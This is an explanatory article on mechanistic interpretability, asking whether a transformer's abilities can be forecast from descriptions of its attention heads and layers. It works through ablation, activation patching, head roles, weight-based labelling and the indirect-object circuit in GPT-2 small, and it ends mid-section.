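# Whether a Language Model's Abilities Can Be Predicted from Its Attention Heads and Layers

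## Attention heads, layers and what counts as prediction

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Most are transformers, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

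People design the training procedure, and training sets the weights, the billions of numbers inside the heads and MLPs. Nobody specifies in advance what the finished model will be able to do. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that makers and users of large models still routinely discover capabilities they did not know about, even years after training. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

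Mechanistic interpretability tries to close that gap by working out what the weights compute. Prediction is one of its aims. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Most results so far concern parts of a model. Researchers can describe some individual heads quite well, and for a few narrow tasks they can identify the heads that matter. Whether such knowledge is enough to tell what the whole model can do, such as long division or writing a sonnet, is a separate question, and the answer depends a good deal on what one means by predicting.

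### From tokens to text

Every token has a number in a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3 models has 128,000 entries, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. The model begins by looking up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned during training. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

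The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. The residual stream does no processing of its own. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel: each head and each MLP takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. For a layer with 32 heads, the update at one position is

m = x + h₁ + h₂ + … + h₃₂

x′ = m + MLP(m)

where x is the vector on its way into the layer, each h is the output of one head, m is the intermediate sum, and x′ is the vector that goes on to the next layer. The 32 heads work in parallel, so none of them has access to what the others in the same layer have just added; the MLP does. A head's output depends on the vectors at earlier positions as well as on x (the next section explains how). An MLP's output depends on its own position alone, which makes the heads the only route by which information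 passes from one token to another.

The two lines leave out normalisation, a rescaling step that modern models apply before the heads and again before the MLP. Some transformers also order the steps differently. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one of them, GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers of 16 heads. In GPT-J, the MLP runs alongside the heads and receives x instead of m.

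After the last layer the model turns the final vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores s into probabilities:

p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary.

A sampling procedure then either picks a token at random according to these probabilities or, as *Failure by Interference* (2025) notes, takes the most probable one. The program appends the token to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. It generates even a whole essay this way, one token at a time.

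Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards, has 32 layers of 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. Within a layer, groups of four heads share some of their weights. The 70-billion-parameter version has 5,120 heads, and the 405-billion-parameter version has 16,128.

Because every component works by addition, the final vector is the sum of the embedding and all the head and MLP outputs. For Llama 3.1 8B, that makes 1,057 vectors: one embedding, 1,024 head outputs and 32 MLP outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) carries the sum through to the scores, showing how much each head directly raised or lowered the score of a given word. This breakdown is useful and exact, but it is available only after the model has run, because every term except the embedding depends on terms that earlier layers produced.

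### Removing a component, and replacing its output

Researchers test whether a component matters by interfering with it. Ablation is the blunter method. They overwrite the component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and see what changes. Suppose that a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher sets the output of one MLP to zero and runs the prompt again, and the score for "Rome" drops. The MLP evidently contributed something, but the experiment doesn't show what. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the model's internal values on this prompt carry several facts at once, including that the sentence is in English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the statement is about a location. Damage to any of these could lower the score for "Rome".

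Another problem with zeros is that later layers may never have received such a value during training, so the model may fail because the input is unfamiliar and not because anything useful is missing. Using the average is a little more principled, but in practice the choice may matter less than this suggests. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the two on sets of heads and MLPs and found that the resulting drops in accuracy correlated at between 0.90 and 0.97.

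Activation patching is more selective. The researcher replaces a component's value with the one it produced on a different prompt, instead of erasing it. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves an internal value from one layer. The model then processes "The Colosseum is in" without interference, for comparison. In the last run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again with the saved Eiffel Tower value in place of its own. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the value carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

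Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so the shift can't be due to either of those shared features. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest other pairs for studying other parts of the computation. Comparing the Colosseum sentence with an Italian version can locate where the model keeps track of the language, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" can locate where it determines which fact to recall. However, a patching result holds only for the prompts in the experiment and doesn't show how the model behaves on others.

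### Four questions about a component and an ability

Heimersheim and Nanda also give an invented example that helps separate several ideas. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in an early layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, a single unit inside a later MLP, responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". No other part of the model affects the completion. We can ask four different questions about this arrangement.

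| Question | How to answer it | Answer for "Nobel Peace Prize" |
|---|---|---|
| What does the component do? | Observe it on many texts and test the description | The head copies the previous word forward |
| Does the ability fail without it? | Ablate the component and run the task | Yes, for the head and for the neuron |
| Does a set of components suffice for the ability? | Remove everything else and run the task | Yes: the embeddings, the head and the neuron |
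| Could one have forecast the ability from descriptions of the components? | Reason from the descriptions, then run the task as a check | Yes: given both descriptions, "Prize" follows |

Here the answers all line up. In real models they come apart.

A correct description of a head does not show that the model needs it. If two heads both copy the previous word, and either one is enough to activate a neuron, ablating one of them changes nothing, even if its description was accurate. Heimersheim and Nanda mention real examples called backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task.

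Finding a component that an ability needs also does not mean finding enough components to produce that ability. The embeddings are necessary for "Prize", but they are necessary for everything else the model does too, so their necessity does not explain how it does any of these things. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) traced the connections behind four models' handling of animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things. When the 20 most important connections were disrupted, a measure of how much of the behaviour survived fell below 0.1 in every model. But the sets of connections that could sustain the behaviour were often large and widely spread.

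Researchers use "sufficient" for two different tests. In the first, they patch a value from a successful run into a failing run and check whether the failing run then succeeds. The "Prize" neuron is sufficient by itself on this test, since its saved output already contains the result of the head's copying. In the second, stricter test, they remove everything outside the proposed set and check whether the remainder still performs. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) did this with a model of protein sequences, setting every component to zero except those in the proposed circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identified computation. Only the stricter test shows that the set could do the job alone, but it is awkward to run. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), which studies how models make verbs agree with their subjects, avoids ablating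 everything outside the circuit because it is difficult to define what "everything outside" covers.

A forecast starts from descriptions of a model's heads and layers and predicts an ability that nobody has yet tested. Ablation studies and tests of sufficiency start with an ability that someone has already observed. In an ablation study, for example, the researcher measures performance on a task the model is known to do, removes a head and measures again. The "Nobel" case makes forecasting look easy because two sentences describe the entire mechanism.

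### What a sonnet asks for

Writing a sonnet is a better test of the idea, because it combines requirements of very different kinds.

- The poem has fourteen lines, so something must keep count or otherwise bring the poem to an end at the right place.
- It has a metre. In English this is usually iambic pentameter, ten syllables to a line with the stress on every second one.
- The line endings follow a rhyme scheme. Shakespeare's runs ABAB CDCD EFEF GG, which means that the last word of line 1 must rhyme with the last word of line 3, some twenty syllables later. The Italian form opens with ABBA ABBA and varies after that.
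- The argument turns. Italian sonnets tend to change direction after the eighth line; English ones may do so there or hold the turn back until the final couplet.
- It makes sense throughout, as sentences and as a poem about something.

A short program can count the lines of a sonnet. Checking its rhymes takes a pronouncing dictionary and a rule for what counts as a rhyme, because Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 pairs "temperate" with "date", which modern readers may well not accept. Nobody has a mechanical test for whether a sonnet's turn, its shift in thought, is good. So the claim that a model "can write a sonnet" is not definite until someone states which prompts count, who or what judges the poems, and how often the model has to succeed.

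The requirements are also a poor fit for the way a transformer works. Its tokens are vocabulary entries with no pronunciation attached, so the model can learn about sound only from text. A sonnet of roughly 600 characters is about 150 tokens by the Llama figure, so writing one takes about 150 passes through all the layers, each conditional on the text so far. Sharkey and colleagues note that capabilities often span many such steps, while most mechanistic research examines the prediction of a single token.

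### A shorter route than running the model

In one sense the model's behaviour is entirely predictable. The weights, the prompt and the sampling procedure, including any random numbers it draws, determine the output, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model to find out what it will write.

The ability to write sonnets is just as fixed, and one can say exactly what it is. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. So the chance that a given prompt yields a sonnet is

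A = Σ p(t₁) × p(t₂ | t₁) × … × p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

where every probability also depends on the prompt and the sum runs over all the token sequences that the judge would accept as sonnets. The weights determine A completely. They do not put it within reach, because a vocabulary of 128,000 allows a number of 150-token sequences that is more than 700 digits long, and no one can add up even the acceptable ones. What people do is ask the model for a hundred sonnets and count the good ones. That is an estimate of A, and a perfectly respectable one, but it comes from running the model on the task.

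It is still an open question whether there is a shorter route to A. A forecast here is a statement of whether, or how well, a model does a task, made without running the model on that task. A person who worked through the descriptions of all 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs, calculating what each would add at each of 150 steps, would not be forecasting, because they would be running the model by hand. Descriptions as long and detailed as the weights would save no work, so useful ones have to leave out most of the detail and still give the right answer.

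Such a route would be useful even when the model is easy to run. A set of test prompts is finite, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, and a model may behave differently in situations that nobody thought to include. They also discuss predicting what a model cannot do. If researchers could list all of a model's components and found none related to biological weapons, they could infer that the model probably cannot explain how to make one. Fairly crude descriptions of the components might be enough for that inference, but the list would have to be complete.

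Researchers have already predicted a model's benchmark score without examining its attention heads or layers. Before training the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, Meta's researchers trained a series of much smaller models, using up to 10²² arithmetic operations for each, compared with 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the large one. They fitted one curve relating the amount of computation to the probability that a model assigns to correct answers on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions. They fitted a second curve relating that probability to accuracy, this time also using the older Llama 2 models. Extended to the large model, the two curves only slightly underestimated its eventual score. This was a prediction by any reasonable standard, but it gave only one accuracy figure for one benchmark. The curves can't be used to predict which questions the model will get wrong, or how well it will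 do at a task that has no benchmark to fit. Knowledge of the heads and layers would have to help with those predictions to be useful.

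## What a single attention head computes

At each position in the text, an attention head assigns a weight to every token up to and including the current one. It then gathers information from those tokens in proportion to the weights and adds the result to the residual stream. Four matrices learned in training, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, determine both steps.

Write xᵢ for the vector in the residual stream at the current position i, and xⱼ for the vector at some position j no later than i. The head first computes three shorter vectors:

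query: qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ

key: kⱼ = W_K xⱼ

value: vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

In Llama 3.1 8B each of these has 128 numbers, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream. The query and the key serve only for comparison. The larger their dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results), the more weight position j receives. The value holds what the head passes on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give the remaining steps, which in the notation used here are

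aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d), with the sum running over every position m up to i

hᵢ = W_O (Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ), with the sum running over every position j up to i

where d is the length of the query, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and hᵢ is the vector that the head adds to the stream. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so a head can't ignore the whole text. Even when nothing matches, the weight has to go somewhere.

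### Where to look and what to copy

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the four matrices only matter in pairs. Substituting the first three lines into the other two gives

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

hᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

The query-key matrix W_QK determines which tokens the head attends to, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what each of those tokens contributes to the head's output. Individual queries and keys have no meaning of their own, because doubling W_Q and halving W_K would change all of them without changing the head's behaviour.

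A toy example shows how the two parts work. Suppose the residual stream has only four numbers. The first is high for days of the week, the second is high when the text is about the order of things, the third stands for Monday and the fourth for Tuesday. The text is "After Monday comes". The head uses the second number as its query, the first as its key and the third as its value. Each is a single number, so d = 1. W_O writes the result into the fourth number. At "comes", the query is 2.

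| Token | Vector x | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Monday | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.965 | 1 |
| comes | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 |

The weight on "Monday" is e⁴ / (1 + e⁴ + 1), or about 0.965. The head therefore adds (0, 0, 0, 0.965) to the vector at "comes", which becomes (0, 2, 0, 0.965), and this raises the final score of "Tuesday". If W_O wrote to the third number instead of the fourth, the attention weights would be the same, but the head would copy "Monday" by raising its score. If the second number at "comes" were 1 instead of 2, the weight on "Monday" would fall to 0.79 and the head's output would shrink in proportion, but it would still raise the score of "Tuesday".

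In a model with one layer of heads and no MLPs, this split accounts for everything the heads do. Each head receives only token embeddings with some information about position. Multiplying W_QK and W_OV by the embedding and unembedding matrices (the unembedding converts the final vector to scores) gives two tables with a row and a column for every token. One shows how strongly each token attends to every other token, and the other shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Elhage and colleagues read such tables for small models and judged that 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying. They also found errors that could be predicted from the tables without running the model. For example, one head raised the score of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". Because a head's effect on the scores depends only on the token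 attended to, here "keep", this head also has to raise "bay" after "keep … in" and "mind" after "keep … at".

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to a large database, which isn't mysterious but is too big for anyone to hold in mind. Naming a head's role summarises its tables.

### Heads with a documented role

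Previous-token heads are the simplest to describe because position largely determines which token they attend to. Many current models encode position by rotating pairs of numbers in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position in the text. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on the distance between the tokens. A suitable W_QK can make the score highest at a distance of one. Elhage and colleagues show a head in a one-layer model that attends to either the current token or the one before it. Their evidence is the attention pattern, which doesn't show how the model uses the information the head copies.

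Successor heads are easier to connect with something a model can do. Pythia-1.4B, an open model, completes "If this is January, the next is" with "February". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads behind this ability, using a test that depends only on the weights. They took tokens from eight kinds of sequence, including numerals up to 200, number words, days, months and letters. They passed each token's embedding through the first MLP, multiplied it by a head's W_OV and converted the result directly to scores. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. Heads that pass for more than half of the tokens count as successor heads, and the researchers found them in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. The test is lenient in one respect, because it ignores how the rest of the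 vocabulary scores.

Gould and colleagues then examined the strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B to see how one head could handle so many sequences. The vectors it receives contain features for the last digit of a token's place in its sequence, so "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share a feature. When the researchers fed one of these features to the head in isolation, the output favoured numbers ending in the next digit. They also trained a simple linear classifier to recover the last digit from the vectors for numerals. Without further training, it was right on 94 of 102 tokens from other sequences, such as days and letters. The head apparently uses one representation of order for all of them, so "adds one" describes it better than a list of separate facts about days and months.

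The most complete account of a single head is of one in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied head 7 in layer 10, or L10H7 (numbering starts at zero). When the model is given "All's fair in love and", earlier components tend to predict "love" again because the word has already appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score as the next word, which makes "war" more likely.

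Both matrices fit this description. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that same token among the ten whose scores fall most. On the query-key side, McDougall and colleagues used as the query the vector that would predict a given token. The strongest match was that token itself in 95.72% of cases. They then measured how much of the head's work on ordinary web text the description covers. They kept only the downward push on the attended token, and only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. The measure was

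share explained = 1 − D(description only) / D(head removed)

where D is the average distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model's normal output probabilities and those under each intervention. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only where the head looks preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so the description misses more on the output side.

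L10H7 also shows that labels based on narrow tests can mislead. The suppression it performs lowers the model's average error on ordinary text, but earlier work had noticed heads of this kind because they made the correct answer less likely on particular tasks, so they looked like a defect. McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

Retrieval heads get their label from a test of behaviour. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) uses the needle-in-a-haystack task, in which a short passage with the answer (the needle) sits somewhere in a long irrelevant text. As the model writes its answer, a head counts as copying a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the needle and the model produces the same token. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025)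 gives the score as

retrieval score = number of needle tokens the head copies / number of tokens in the needle

A head that copies six tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.6. When developers trained Llama 2 and Qwen further, for longer texts or for chat, the resulting models used the same retrieval heads as the originals. The score only measures whether attention and output coincide, so it cannot by itself show that the head caused the output. It can also miss heads that help a model paraphrase a passage or reason about it, because it counts only exact copying.

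Some heads carry a task, and what they write depends on the examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, big: small, tall:", a model has to infer that the task is to give antonyms. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues used activation patching to find a small number of heads that transmit the task. They added up these heads' outputs on such prompts to get a function vector. When they added this vector to the residual stream on a prompt without any examples, the model performed the task anyway. This is much stronger evidence than an attention pattern, because the heads' output changed what the model did in a new setting. But it doesn't show how the vector represents a task. Function vectors often encode which outputs are possible, such as words of a certain kind, but Todd and colleagues found that this information alone was not enough to reconstruct them.

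The small number of heads used also grows with the size of the model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) used the top 16 heads for two models of about 4 billion parameters and the top 80 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, although adding the vectors did not work in the Gemma models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared these heads with induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before, and found that the two kinds are distinct but correlated.

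### Reading roles from the weights

Each of these studies began with a particular role and searched for heads that fitted it. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tried to go through all the heads in a model without running it. Their method, MAPS, builds the same kind of output table that Elhage and colleagues used for one-layer models:

M = E W_OV U

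E is the embedding matrix and U is the unembedding matrix. The table's entry in row s and column t estimates how much the head promotes token t when it attends to token s. For all but one model, the researchers first pass the embeddings through the first MLP. The table is too large to read, so they check it against lists of word pairs for 20 relations, such as country and capital, word and first letter, or adjective and comparative. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs (s, t) where t is among the k highest entries in row s. For most relations, k is 10 in GPT-2 and Pythia and 25 in Llama 3.1, which has a larger vocabulary.

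A head is labeled if it scores at least 15%. The Pythia list has 32 countries, so a head needs to promote the right capital for only five of them. Random matrices with similar statistics almost never reach this threshold. None did in five of the six models, and in GPT-2 xl, 5 did, compared with 250 of the model's 1,200 real heads.

Elhelo and Geva checked the labels by running the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recording whether each head's output favoured "London". In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from the weights correlated with the scores from these runs at 0.85 for capitals and 0.95 for copying names, but only 0.44 for matching an occupation to a workplace.

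They also removed the 75 heads in Pythia 12B with the highest country-to-capital scores, and accuracy on capitals fell from 0.97 to zero. Removing the same number of other heads at random left it at 0.95, and accuracy on two control tasks did not fall. However, only 31 of the 75 heads had reached the 15% threshold, so the test also removed heads that had not qualified for the label. In some other cases, removing heads had no effect. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right pronoun for a noun 98% of the time with or without the 35 heads that scored for that relation, so it evidently did not need them for this test.

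If the labels could be used to predict a model's abilities, models with more heads labelled for a relation should generally do better at the matching task. Elhelo and Geva did not set out to test this, but they published the number of labelled heads and each model's accuracy before any ablation, so readers can compare the two.

| Model | Capitals: heads, accuracy | First letters: heads, accuracy | Categories (tiger, animal): heads, accuracy |
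|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 xl | 60, 0.88 | 4, 0.18 | 17, 0.71 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 26, 0.97 | 13, 1.00 | 11, 0.78 |
| Pythia 12B | 31, 0.97 | 13, 0.91 | 19, 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5, 0.89 | 15, 1.00 | 0, 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26, 0.84 | 19, 1.00 | 13, 0.79 |

GPT-2 xl has the fewest labelled heads for first letters and mostly fails at them, as one would expect if head counts predicted ability. But it has twelve times as many heads for capitals as Llama 3.1 8B and about the same accuracy. For categories, Llama 3.1 8B has no labelled heads and is still right 74% of the time. The comparison is rough because the word lists and the value of k differ between the model families. Still, it is evidence against inferring that a model lacks an ability because it lacks a labelled component, at least with labels of this kind.

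The same caution applies to the one relation of the 20 that depends on sound, pairing a word with its homophone ("sea" and "see"). No head reached the threshold in five of the models, but two did in Llama 3.1 70B, where the top score was 0.16. This doesn't show that the smaller models lack information about pronunciation, because MAPS can find only what a head expresses as a mapping from one token to another. The information may be stored elsewhere or in another form.

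### How many heads have a label

A list of 20 relations leaves most heads without a description. For GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, Elhelo and Geva therefore derived descriptions from the weights. They found the 30 tokens whose embeddings each head's W_OV amplifies most, listed the five tokens the head promotes most for each, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. One head in Pythia 6.9B maps "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another maps "retinal" to "eye" and "caries" to "dental". A head in GPT-2 xl links science fiction terms, such as "Klingon" to "starship".

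GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in these two models, but probably fewer than half of the heads have a reliable description. Five graduate students checked a sample of 272 heads and agreed with GPT-4o in 80% of cases on whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see. If the sample is typical, about 17% of all heads have a spurious description and roughly 45% have a real one. GPT-4o described between 60% and 96% of heads per layer in the middle and upper layers, but only 20% to 60% in the early and last ones.

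Later work has not replaced these figures with a fuller count for newer models. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) plots all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and marks the functional groups of the twenty that rank highest. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) write that most analyses of attention patterns still rely on manual inspection or handcrafted rules, which do not scale. The largest model they study, the 15-billion-parameter StarCoder2, has 1,920 heads. They trained an image model on 72 million attention patterns from the StarCoder2 family to find recurring shapes automatically. They could predict from the patterns alone whether a completion of Java code would be correct, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. This method helps identify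 which heads to study further, but it does not yet explain what those heads do.

A head can also fit more than one label. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads that MAPS matched to a relation had roles in more than one of its four broad categories (algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation). In Llama 3.1 70B the share was 11%. L10H7 has one main role according to McDougall and colleagues, but its weights also match various other relations. These findings are compatible because the weights show what the head would write if it attended to a given token, while its behavior on web text shows what it mostly does in practice.

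### What a label leaves out

MAPS examines only W_OV, so its labels don't show when a head attends to the relevant token. Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 small scores 0.88 for name copying based on its weights. On the prompt "This is a document about" followed by a name, its output promoted the name in only 23% of cases. With a prompt that gave examples of copying, "John->John; Donna->Donna", it did so in 92%. The W_OV matrix was identical in both tests, and the difference came from how much the head attended to the name.

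Reading W_QK as well does not fully solve the problem. By layer 8, the vector at a name's position includes what eight earlier layers have added to the name's embedding. Those additions affect both how well the position matches a query and what the head copies from it. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their query-key test on L10H7, which used pure single-token vectors that do not completely represent what the head receives in practice.

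A head's label also doesn't describe what the rest of the model does with the head's output. This omission matters less for L10H7, because only one layer comes after it and most of its effect on the model's error goes directly to the final scores. Heads in early layers mostly produce output that other components use, which may be why a projection onto the vocabulary explains fewer of them. In the invented "Nobel Peace Prize" model, if the neuron were deleted, the description of the head would still be correct, but the model would no longer complete the phrase.

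## How heads in different layers combine

Whatever a head adds to the residual stream becomes part of the input to every later layer. If a later head uses it, the two heads compose, and together they can do things that neither does alone. Induction heads are the best-known example. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text, an induction head predicts B when A appears again. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

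In the text "D A B C A", each letter is one token. The previous-token head marks each position with the identity of the token before it, so B carries the mark "after A". The mark and the token's own identity occupy different parts of the residual stream, so later layers can use both. At the final A, the induction head uses the current token as its query, the marks as its keys and the tokens themselves as its values. Suppose a match between query and key scores 4 and anything else scores 0.

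| Token | Mark from the earlier head | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | none | 0 | 0.017 |
| A | after D | 0 | 0.017 |
| B | after A | 4 | 0.932 |
| C | after B | 0 | 0.017 |
| A | after C | 0 | 0.017 |

The weight on B is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4), so the head copies mostly B and raises its score as the next token. Without the marks, all five positions would score the same. The induction head would then copy an even blend of the whole text, and A would come out strongest because it occurs twice. Without the induction head, B would still carry its mark, but nothing would use it. A head that simply compared the current token with the earlier tokens would attend to A and copy A. (The next section covers the proof that a single layer cannot do induction efficiently.)

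Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in small models with two layers of heads and no MLPs. They tested the heads on random tokens repeated several times, so knowing which words usually go together couldn't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) used this test to define induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. On a repeated random sequence, an induction head must attend to tokens that came after earlier copies of the current one, and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to. They also proposed that these heads match and copy things that are only similar, and that this accounts for most of a model's ability to use its context. Their evidence for this last claim is causal in small models but mainly correlational in large ones.

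### Queries, keys and values

The previous section gave a head's attention score as xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ / √d. To see where an earlier head enters, write g for its output and r for everything else in the stream, so that xᵢ = rᵢ + gᵢ and xⱼ = rⱼ + gⱼ. Leaving out normalisation, the score times √d is then

rᵢᵀ W_QK rⱼ + gᵢᵀ W_QK rⱼ + rᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ + gᵢᵀ W_QK gⱼ

The first term does not involve the earlier head. The second is query composition (Q-composition), in which the earlier head changes the later head's query. The third is key composition (K-composition), in which the earlier head changes the later head's key at position j. The last term combines Q-composition and K-composition. Induction relies on the third term, where rᵢ contains the current token and gⱼ contains the mark.

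V-composition affects what the later head copies:

hᵢ = Σ aᵢⱼ W_OV rⱼ + Σ aᵢⱼ W_OV gⱼ

The earlier head's output is itself a weighted sum, gⱼ = Σ bⱼₖ W′_OV xₖ, where b and W′_OV are that head's attention weights and output-value matrix and xₖ is the vector it received at position k. Substituting this into the last term gives

Σ Σ aᵢⱼ bⱼₖ W_OV W′_OV xₖ, with the sums running over j and k

When a head moves information that a head in an earlier layer wrote, their combined effect has the same form as the output of a single head. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. For example, two heads that each attend one token back make a virtual head that attends two tokens back.

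A previous-token head and a later head that finds a match and copies something can produce a completely different result if the type of connection between them changes.

| Connection | What the later head compares | What it copies | Prediction after "D A B C A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | The current token with each token's predecessor | The token | B |
| Queries | The current token's predecessor with each token | The token | C |
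| Values | The current token with each token | The token's predecessor | D or C |

A researcher who had only the labels "previous-token head" and "matching and copying head" could not tell which of these the model would do.

The weights give some indication of which heads are connected. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues used

‖W_QK W′_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W′_OV‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high value means that the later head's keys draw on the directions in which the earlier head writes. In one two-layer model they found substantial composition only through keys, and only with a single head in the first layer. A software bug affected their original diagram of these scores, so the exact pattern deserves some caution. A separate ablation experiment did show that virtual heads contributed little in that model.

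Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, observed such a connection forming. They trained small models on sequences in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appeared twice, then tested them on 25-token segments with a different mix of tokens. A two-layer model learned to copy the new segments. As its error on them dropped, the directions the first layer wrote in aligned with those the second layer's W_QK used. A one-layer model learned only which tokens were common. But when the training data contained fewer than about 740 different segments, the two-layer model failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 training steps, and with small sets it could memorise the segments instead.

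### The circuit for indirect object identification

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 small. The model's task is to finish a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's score was 3.56 higher on average.

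A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads, in seven classes, that carry out something like this procedure.

| Class | Where it acts | Where it attends | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | First "John" | Mark "went" as coming after "John" |
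| Duplicate-token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Record where the first "John" was |
| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Record the same thing, using the mark |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
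| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Varies | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The circuit uses all three kinds of composition. The previous-token heads affect the induction heads' keys. The S-inhibition heads take the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads as values and move them to the end of the sentence. There they affect the name movers' queries, so that the name movers attend most to "Mary". One of the negative name movers is L10H7, the copy-suppression head from the previous section.

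Wang and colleagues found these connections by working backwards from the final scores using path patching. This method replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, such as the route from one head to the name movers' queries, whereas ordinary activation patching replaces it for every later component. The effect can therefore be attributed to the chosen connection. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated.

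This method also shows what information the heads pass on. Changing the position of the first "John" in the information from the induction and duplicate-token heads had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the names but keeping the positions had less than 8% of that effect. The induction and duplicate-token heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, and the S-inhibition heads use this position as a pointer. From the usual description of an induction head, one would expect it to raise the score of "went" after the second "John", but not to help choose "Mary" five tokens later.

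### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. Let F be the average difference between the scores of the right and wrong names, M the full model and C the circuit. To run C alone, they replaced the outputs of all heads outside it with their averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and left the MLPs running.

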